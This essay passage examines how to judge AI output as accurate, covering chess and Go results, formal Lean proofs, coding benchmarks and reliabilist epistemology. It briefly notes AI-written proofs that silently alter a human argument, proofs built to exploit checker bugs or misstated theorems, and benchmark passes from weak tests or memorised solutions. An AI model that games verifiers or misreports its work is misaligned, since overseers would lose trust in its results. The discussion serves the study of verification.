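Deep Blue was lucky to win the second game against Kasparov. Kasparov resigned, but later analysis indicated that he could have forced a draw, because Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square near the end. The move was a mistake even though Kasparov didn't notice it, and anyone who looked only at the result would have missed it too.

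People who judge by results can reply that they should judge a system's policy, the rule by which it picks its outputs, by how often it succeeds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky already do this, since they claim only that Deep Blue's moves would *tend* to lead to wins. This is a good reply, but judging a policy takes many trials. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one. If two players are equally good, a given one of them has a 6 in 32 chance, or about 19 per cent, of winning at least four games out of five, so the match alone was weak evidence that AlphaGo was stronger. A later version then won 60 games out of 60 against human players, which has a chance of about one in a quintillion if the players are equal.

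Smaller differences take longer to detect. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a new version of a Go program beats the old one 60 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which are the usual choices. If the games are independent and none is drawn, the number she needs is approximately

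n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent power. She would need about a dozen games if the new version won 90 per cent of them, and about 19,600 if it won 51 per cent.

Unlike a Go program, which can play 194 games, a company can't carry out the same merger repeatedly. People can instead judge a one-time decision by how likely it was to succeed when they made it, whatever happened afterwards. KataGo estimates this for single moves in Go. Outside games, though, the estimate depends on a model of the world, so people also have to ask whether that model is true.

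### The wrong goal

The rules of chess define winning exactly, but most goals are vaguer. If a passenger in London asks for "the airport" and the driver takes her to Heathrow when her flight leaves from Gatwick, he has done what she said without getting her to her flight. An engineer who asks for a faster program may not mention that it also has to run on the ten-year-old computers in the warehouse.

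The standard defined here handles both cases because it refers to the result the person wanted, whatever she said. By this standard, the trip to Heathrow was a failure. But this makes success harder to measure, since what the person wanted may not be written down anywhere. Any written measure is a substitute for it, and a system can exploit the difference. People also don't always know what they want until they see what they got. A couple who ask for the cheapest possible holiday may find themselves in a dormitory with ten strangers and realize that they also wanted a private room.

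### Side effects

Unlike chess moves, most plans have effects that matter beyond the goal itself. The friend in Yudkowsky's example could get him to the airport on time by driving through red lights. Yampolskiy claims that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. It isn't clear how anyone would count them, but the worry remains even if only some do, because nobody has checked the side effects of a method that nobody foresaw.

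Bostrom and Yudkowsky would include the side effects in the goal. They want designers to specify good behaviour in terms such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". They imagine an engineer who has no idea how her aeroplane will fly, even whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that it will be very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but they can't see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general system working on problems its makers never imagined.

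Such a guarantee is possible only if the system works out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster does not do. People would also need a way to tell a trustworthy assurance from wishful thinking, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this would mean verifying what the system is trying to do.

The right definition of the goal includes avoiding harm, since a plan that gets the passenger to the airport but injures a cyclist has not achieved what she wanted. This definition is less useful for measuring accuracy, because side effects often fall on people who aren't using the system. A navigation app might get all its users home five minutes sooner by sending them down a quiet street past a school. The users would all report success, and the app's makers might never hear from the schoolchildren's parents.

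### Results that come too late

According to Hassabis, the value of the stone AlphaGo placed on move 37 became clear about a hundred moves later, that same afternoon. A plan for planting a forest may take 60 years to succeed or fail, and by then the people who had to decide whether to follow it will have retired or died.

One remedy is to estimate progress along the way. AlphaGo did this throughout its games, and usually well. In its fourth game against Lee Sedol, Lee's move 78 surprised even top professionals and turned the game in his favour. At move 79 AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87, after AlphaGo had already replied badly, and AlphaGo lost the game. The estimate failed after an unusual move, when people would most want to rely on it.

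A late result can still show that a plan was accurate. If the forest thrives, the plan was accurate all along, and the delay affected only when people could find out. But a late result doesn't help anyone decide in the meantime. The engineer with the faster program has to choose this week whether to install it, and she won't know whether it works until she sees if the company's accounts come out right at the end of the year.

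## Accurate means passing a check against a specification

The engineer could decide this week if she had an exact statement of what the program must do and a way to confirm that the new code does it. People usually call an output "correct" when it meets its specification. Nobody can tell whether a program is correct in this sense until someone has said what it is supposed to do. Correctness depends on the specification, so the same Ariane code could be correct for one rocket but not for the next.

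An incorrect output can still pass a check, as when a careless teacher puts a tick next to a wrong sum.

A specification can easily omit a necessary condition. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always outputs "1, 2, 3" would be correct under that specification. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appears there. In general, a program P is correct if the required relation R(x, P(x)) holds for every allowed input x. For sorting, R consists of these two conditions, and a program that satisfies them is correct whatever method it uses.

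### Finding and checking

One way to split 8,633 into two smaller factors is to try dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes fail, and the 24th, 89, gives exactly 97. Checking these factors takes much less work, because it requires only one multiplication: 89 × 97 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633. That multiplication confirms the factors whether they came from repeated division, a neural network or a guess.

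The difference in work between checking factors and finding them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit factors by the school method takes about 90,000 products of single digits. Finding those factors by trying every prime could take more than 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but the same multiplication checks the answer from any of them.

Mathematicians like to tell a story about this. At a meeting in New York in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole walked to the blackboard and worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down without having said a word. The audience applauded. Cole later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. (The story may have improved in the telling, but the multiplication is right.)

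Not every claim is this easy to check. A delivery driver can confirm that a route through 40 towns is under 900 kilometres by adding up the distances. Confirming that no other route is shorter is much harder, because the claim is about all the other routes. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but can't be found quickly by any method, though nobody has proved it.

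OpenAI's theorem on the Fourier transform includes the claim that no circuit can use substantially fewer operations than the stated number. There are infinitely many possible circuits, so nobody could confirm this by trying them all. A proof makes the claim checkable because it is a finite text that someone can go through one step at a time.

### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in principle do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they use software. The paper's examples include the four-colour theorem, whose original computer proof nobody could check in full by hand.

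In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. A component called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. Other parts of Lean help people find proofs, and AI systems can write whole proofs. None of these needs to be trustworthy, because the kernel still checks whatever they produce.

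This is why it doesn't matter whether anyone understands the prover. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, discusses another of OpenAI's results, which beats a method he helped discover. As he understands it, none of the company's employees know how the model works, and most of them don't understand the papers they released. That would be a good reason to distrust a paper backed only by the company's word, but not to doubt a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted. Cole's audience likewise didn't need to know how he had found his factors.

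The Fourier theorem shows what such a check involves. According to Maier, the formal statement is short and readable. It defines a gate as forming a weighted sum of two earlier values, measures a transform by the smallest number of gates that computes it exactly, and gives the bounds. An outside blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the proof within a day of the release, in about four hours on an Apple computer, and found no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Ikesan also tried the check on a false target by changing the exponent of the logarithm in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the check rejected it.

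Ikesan's rebuild could have been stricter. It used Lean's standard kernel without a second, independently written one, and Ikesan had to apply four small patches by hand. OpenAI's paper also has a corollary about multiplying polynomials that is not part of the formal proof, so readers have to check its proof themselves.

Checking can also take a lot of computing. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. His own machine ran out of memory, but the proof passed on one that Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result in its October release took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT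 Pro, so finding a result may no longer take an AI system more computing than checking it. But a check still has the advantage that people can run it without understanding the proof.

### What people still have to trust

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends that a person write the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. A tool called Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer), runs one or more checkers on it, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. People still have to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that Comparator and the sandbox work, that no bug affects all the checkers, and that the statement means what they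 think it means.

The logic is probably the safest of these assumptions. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory, with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino and Bresolin, 2026) proves that the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are also provable in both systems. So a mathematician who doubts Lean's logic on such a statement has to doubt something close to the usual foundations of mathematics.

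The kernel is a program, though, and programs have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof was not evidence against the conjecture, because it relied on a bug in the kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel skipped a check on part of a certain kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

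The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared using independent checkers to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one.

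That is a good answer to Paulson about independent checkers, but his objection that Lean's kernel does too much still stands. Other proof assistants assume a few simple principles and build complicated definitions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles such definitions.

Lean's developers have since tried to prove that a checker is itself correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker proved never to accept a contradiction as long as the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Relying on the official kernel is slightly circular, but a bug in it would matter here only if the proof about con-leche happened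 to depend on that bug. A bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause errors, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the two versions match.

When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. He writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

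### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel could not check whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard's Xena post gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because the kernel will never accept a proof of the statement.

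A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, such as 20 = 7 + 13. Karazoupis replaced "p + q equals n" with what amounts to "p + q − n equals 0". The two look equivalent, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the new condition for 20, because 6 − 20 gives 0, and they also satisfy it for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

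Karazoupis set out to mislead, but mismatches also occur when nobody intends to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a less general result, Corollary 5.4 in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed that it did.

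The papers without Lean code show why the check is useful. OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error, and its notes on the release warn that some unformalised results "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

A two-line statement is easy to read, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom had an AI system prove it in Lean, and Buzzard reports that understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. AI also wrote the definitions, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That's reasonable up to a point, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem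 false. But a successful proof doesn't protect against errors like Karazoupis's, which make a statement easier to prove.

A formal proof can also differ from the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

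Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest step in the Lean code needs five, so its result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't verify the written proof. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work should check it first.

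### An old argument about proving programs correct

Computer scientists debated the value of formal proofs long before AI systems could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians explain the proof to each other, look for holes, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, and bad proofs tend not to survive. Proofs that programs are correct get no such treatment, because they are long and dull. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who gave a 300-line program to a verifier and came back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They saw no reason to believe such a proof, because nobody would discuss it.

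The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can show what an algorithm does on an abstract machine, but programs run on physical ones. People learn from experience what a physical machine will do, so no proof can guarantee it.

Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that the article was irresponsible and dangerous and misrepresented their field. The logician Jon Barwise, who was calmer, agreed that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of a computer, but pointed out that all applied mathematics is about models. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will carry a lorry is also reasoning about a model, and most people would still want her to do the calculation.

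Barwise's reply seems right. Fetzer shows that a proof can't rule out every failure, but a proof can still rule out many. Someone trying to prove that Ariane's velocity always fits into 16 bits would have had to write down how fast the rocket could go, and the proof would have failed with Ariane 5's figure. It would not have ruled out hardware faults, such as a loose wire.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read the proofs, but they did not foresee how much scrutiny a single checker would get. Thousands of people use Lean's kernel, some spend their days trying to break it, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. Once people trust a checker, they don't need to read the 20,000 lines, but they still need to read the specification. They may not read that either, since the 5,600 lines of definitions for the finite simple groups are also long and dull.

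### Program tests

Most programs are never proved correct. People run them on some inputs and look at the results, which leaves the other inputs unchecked. Suppose the engineer's new program is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, and her 200 tests are a random sample. The chance that it passes them all is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. Even a program that is wrong on 1 input in 100 would pass all 200 about 13 per cent of the time. Good testers do better than random sampling because they pick inputs they expect to cause trouble, but that works less well when they don't know the program's method.

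In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how well passing the tests predicts whether people would accept a program. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system changes a project's code to solve each problem, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used tools for Python programmers. The changes came from five models, and the maintainers weren't told whether an AI system or a person had written what they were reading.

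Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's, down from 35. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

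The maintainers had several reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes did not solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written, for instance because they were long-winded or did not follow the project's conventions. A badly written change may still give the right result on every input, so the 24-point gap is larger than the share of programs that were incorrect. Maintainers can reasonably want clear code, but the specification that the tests checked did not require it.

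METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code, because the models in its study had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The maintainers had to work without their usual automatic tools, and may have recognised some of the old human changes. The study covered only three projects, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The gap may well differ in size for current models, but the tests still don't cover everything that maintainers look for.

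Tests can also fail good programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and they judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of all the tasks are broken.

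Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict. The tests came from real projects, where developers had written them to confirm one particular change, so they could require details that weren't in the instructions. A program that followed the instructions completely would then fail. Other tasks had tests that covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI had earlier advised people to switch to SWE-Bench Pro because of problems with SWE-bench Verified, but it has now withdrawn that advice.

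The best models' score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorised solutions might explain the rest.

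OpenAI's findings also bear on METR's, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked this by showing the maintainers 31 failed changes for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good solution. That is reassuring, but 27 problems are too few to rule out a rate several times higher. If the tests often rejected good solutions, the true gap between the grader and the maintainers would be smaller than 24 points.

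The engineer still has the old program, so she can go beyond her 200 tests by running both versions on a million inputs and looking for differences. She could also ask the AI system for a formal proof that the two always give the same result, and have Lean check it. The old program would then be the specification, so if it has been rounding some customers' bills the wrong way for ten years, the proof would guarantee that the new one does the same.

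## Acceptable because the source is reliable

Aaronson trusts proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic by default, based only on their source, so he can trust one before anyone has checked it or understood its method. People rely on thermometers and railway timetables in the same way, though few could explain how either is made.

A reliable source can still be wrong, but its reliability offers an answer to the engineer's other problem, whether she is entitled to accept code she cannot fully check.

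### Goldman's theory of justified belief

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this theory process reliabilism. Seeing something nearby in daylight is a reliable process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. A four-year-old who sees a dog in front of her is justified in believing it is there, even though she doesn't know how vision works.

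In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) state the theory that a person's belief at a given time is justified if it results from a reliable process. They also repeat Goldman's example of two espresso machines, one reliable and one unreliable. A good cup from the reliable machine tastes no better than a good cup the unreliable one made by luck, but the reliable machine's owner is more likely to get another good cup tomorrow.

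The theory is attractive for opaque systems because it does not require anyone to follow the steps. If people had to follow every step of a computation before believing the result, they could hardly ever believe a climate simulation.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computers by replacing m with a computer simulation, and called the result computational reliabilism. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends it to machine learning. On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time.

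Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require a reason for thinking that the process is reliable. For example, a well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by placing households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation, so a researcher needs a reason to trust the generator. She then needs a reason to trust whatever test she used on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

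Their requirement makes the theory much more useful to someone who has to make a decision. According to Goldman, the engineer is justified in trusting her new code if the system that wrote it is in fact reliable, even if she has no idea whether it is. That may be correct as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help her decide whether to trust the code.

A person can rely on what Durán calls reliability indicators: methods, measurements, skills and practices that count as evidence that a system is reliable. He contrasts them with transparency, which would justify an output by showing how the algorithm computed it. The indicators are supposed to lie outside the algorithm, so people can use them when its workings are opaque.

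A track record is one such piece of evidence, but reliability is more than that. Durán defines it as a system's tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A new thermometer from a good factory is reliable before anyone has read it. A stopped clock is unreliable even if people have only ever looked at it when it happened to be right.

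### Three types of indicator

Durán's first type is technical performance. The developers of an algorithm that predicts how a patient's disease will develop can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Technical indicators can also count against a system. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients huge overdoses. Without locating the bugs, a hospital could have found out that the makers had tested the software poorly, that the error messages were cryptic, and that the machine had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed.

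Agreement between independently built models is another technical indicator of reliability. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other divided the population into regions connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill. The agreement on timing is encouraging, but the researchers gave both models the same starting conditions, and both could contain the same mistake.

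The second type of indicator is scientific practice, meaning whether people who know the subject have built its concepts and theories into the system. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a system from the company BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help. It drew on research papers and a network of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In the preprint of his chapter *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán imagines a second system that suggests the same drug from patterns in data alone. He calls this approach "just a bunch of data analysis" and holds that researchers would be less justified in believing this system's suggestion until they had connected it to what they knew about the disease.

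Expertise built into a system may also apply only in some places. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, what local doctors thought best. This was a good reason not to rely on its American record in those countries, though it doesn't prove that the doctors were right.

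The third type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, consists of debate, replication and other scrutiny by the people concerned. After one team proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The team largely accepted this. Such scrutiny can also reveal that a model's output means something different from what its users assume. One model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. They were less likely to die because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so a doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would have endangered them.

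Baricitinib is a weaker example for Durán than it seems, because clinical trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients, and doctors could then rely on the trials instead of on the system. The system had suggested something worth testing, much as the neural network did for the mathematicians studying knots. The hard cases for computational reliabilism are those where people must act before anyone can run a trial.

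Durán also gives no method for weighing the indicators against each other, which he acknowledges. If one careful person is impressed by a system's test scores and another is worried by its lack of outside scrutiny, the theory gives no way to settle which of them is right.

### A classifier of criminal faces

Durán's main example of why good test scores are not enough is a 2016 neural network by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained it on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by facial features alone. About 1,120 of the photos showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police.

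The network scored 0.9540 on a measure called the area under the curve. This means that if someone picks one photo at random from each group, the network will give the criminal's photo the higher score for criminality about 95 per cent of the time. Durán takes the result to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the photos correctly, but that share was 89.5 per cent. Both figures are far better than guessing.

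Wu and Zhang also tested whether the network had simply memorised the photos. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the level of chance, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán denies that the score justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws, and who commits one depends on social and economic circumstances, but the network included none of these. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well even though it wrongly put the Earth at the center. Developers can also raise a score by choosing convenient data and settings. In his terms, the classifier had some technical indicators but no connection with what researchers know about crime.

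Durán goes too far when he adds that transparency would not have helped. He argues that pointing to the facial measurements that produced an output only explains how the network reached it. But critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, while the criminals were not. Anyone who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have had a good reason to distrust it. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a method for explaining outputs might show that the network had ignored what matters scientifically.

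Durán's conclusion is right, but a person can reach most of it just by asking what the score covers. The score came from photos in which about 40 per cent of the people were criminals. Suppose the police used the classifier in a town of 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are criminals, and it classified 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people, so about 84 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent. The reference answers were also about convictions and police records, which are not the same as guilt, so the score doesn't measure how well the classifier identifies guilty people.

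### Reliable over which cases?

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has argued that reliabilists need to be much more careful about which cases they count. He imagines someone who cannot see a picture and relies on an AI system that labels it as containing a dog. When the developers tested the system on photos outside its training data, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. But reliabilists have usually assumed that every case in which a process could operate counts. The possible inputs to an image classifier include every arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of those look like television static. The classifier would still assign object labels to many of them. Almost any machine-learning model is therefore unreliable when measured over all possible inputs.

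The image classifiers of the 2010s would have been unreliable even if only realistic pictures counted. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested classifiers on vehicles turned to different angles. The classifiers did well on the usual views but misidentified the vehicles in 97 per cent of possible poses. They mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Those classifiers are long out of date, but Buijsman's argument requires only one system that is useful in ordinary cases and fails in many others.

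A system can also become unreliable without changing. Before the pandemic, some fraud-detection systems treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. When people had to stay at home, many of them bought it, so these purchases became a less reliable sign of fraud.

Buijsman thinks it obvious that people can get justified beliefs from AI systems, so he concludes that reliability must be measured over fewer cases. One way is to describe the process more narrowly, for instance as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles in daylight". But it is hard to decide how narrow the description should be, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. Adding two numbers is an unreliable way to multiply them in general, but it always gives the right answer for 2 × 2. If descriptions can be that narrow, every true output comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false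 one from a perfectly unreliable process, so calling a process reliable adds nothing to calling its output true.

Buijsman instead keeps the description broad and limits the cases to those with similar content and with plausible inputs similar to the actual one. For the output "this is a dog", that means counting the cases where the system reports a dog as well as those where it misses one. People have to choose the range of cases without looking at which ones the system gets right, and the range must not be tiny.

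In a 2018 study, programs that classify faces by gender were right about 99 per cent of the time for white men, but one was right only 65 per cent of the time for women with darker skin. An average over all faces would be misleading for both groups. By Buijsman's rule, a user would be justified in believing the output for a photo of a white man but not for a photo of a black woman.

The rule leaves reliabilists with the question of how similar a case has to be. Baker-Hytch quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson admitting that the same question arises for his own theory. Under that theory, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in similar cases.

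Opacity makes the question harder because people who don't know a system's method don't know which earlier cases resemble the present one in the respects that matter. Durán mentions a classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on whether there was snow in the background. To a person, a husky on snow looks much like a husky on grass, but the classifier identified the one on grass correctly and called the one on snow a wolf. Buijsman gives a good account of what a reliability figure should mean, but people may be unable to calculate that figure for an unfamiliar method.

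### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, raised another objection in a 2020 talk. He thinks some errors are too rare to noticeably change how often a system is right but serious enough to destroy people's grounds for trusting it. Durán illustrates this with a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspect until it places an innocent person at a crime scene. If that is its only error in 10,000 cases, it is still right 99.99 per cent of the time, but Humphreys holds that it is no longer a basis for knowledge.

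Durán begins his defence by considering errors caused by bad luck. An electrical disturbance can flip a bit in a computer's memory and spoil one result, but that is weak evidence that the system is unreliable. He therefore proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and people should look for a fault.

This test works for a flipped bit but less well for language models, which choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every 1,000 answers to the same question. The advice will probably not reappear on the second run, but the model still has the tendency to give it, and reliability is supposed to measure tendencies. Some failures, such as the breakup of the Ariane 5 rocket, cannot be rerun at all. Durán agrees and would treat Ariane 5 as a systematic error.

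Durán traces systematic errors to faults in the indicators. Some indicators hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition system, for example, may have been reliable until people began wearing surgical masks. In that case, he says, users should suspend their trust rather than abandon the system, and trust it again once people stop wearing masks or the developers extend the method to covered faces. Other indicators are the wrong ones, as with the classifier of criminal faces. People may keep using an indicator only until a better one that would undermine their belief becomes available.

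Sometimes the necessary indicator is missing. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Nobody had considered how the system would treat a patient with sick animals. Durán would let scrutiny by doctors and other experts override the other indicators, but only in critical cases, since checking every output by hand would defeat the purpose of having the system.

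This is sensible advice, but much of it applies only after the damage is done. Durán also asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty, which no theory of justification can supply. That is a fair reply to the claim that a single error is always enough to end trust.

Part of the disagreement disappears once people ask how much a record could have shown. If a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it makes none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So someone needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error to be reasonably confident that such errors occur less than once in 10,000 cases. A police force with 500 successful identifications has good evidence that the system is usually right, but not that wrongful identifications are that rare, so it should not be greatly surprised when one occurs.

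### What the indicators leave out

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether indicators outside an algorithm can justify belief in its output, as Durán wants them to. He asks, among other things, how warrant passes from the indicators to the output. Careful programming and lively debate are things people do, and it isn't obvious why they should make a particular output more believable.

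Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope. People trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute the users' reports. He sees nothing "spooky" in this, and declines to say whether the indicators have a special property that makes a system reliable. A plainer answer would be that an indicator is evidence of reliability if systems that have it give true outputs more often than systems that lack it. People could measure this, but Durán offers no such measurements.

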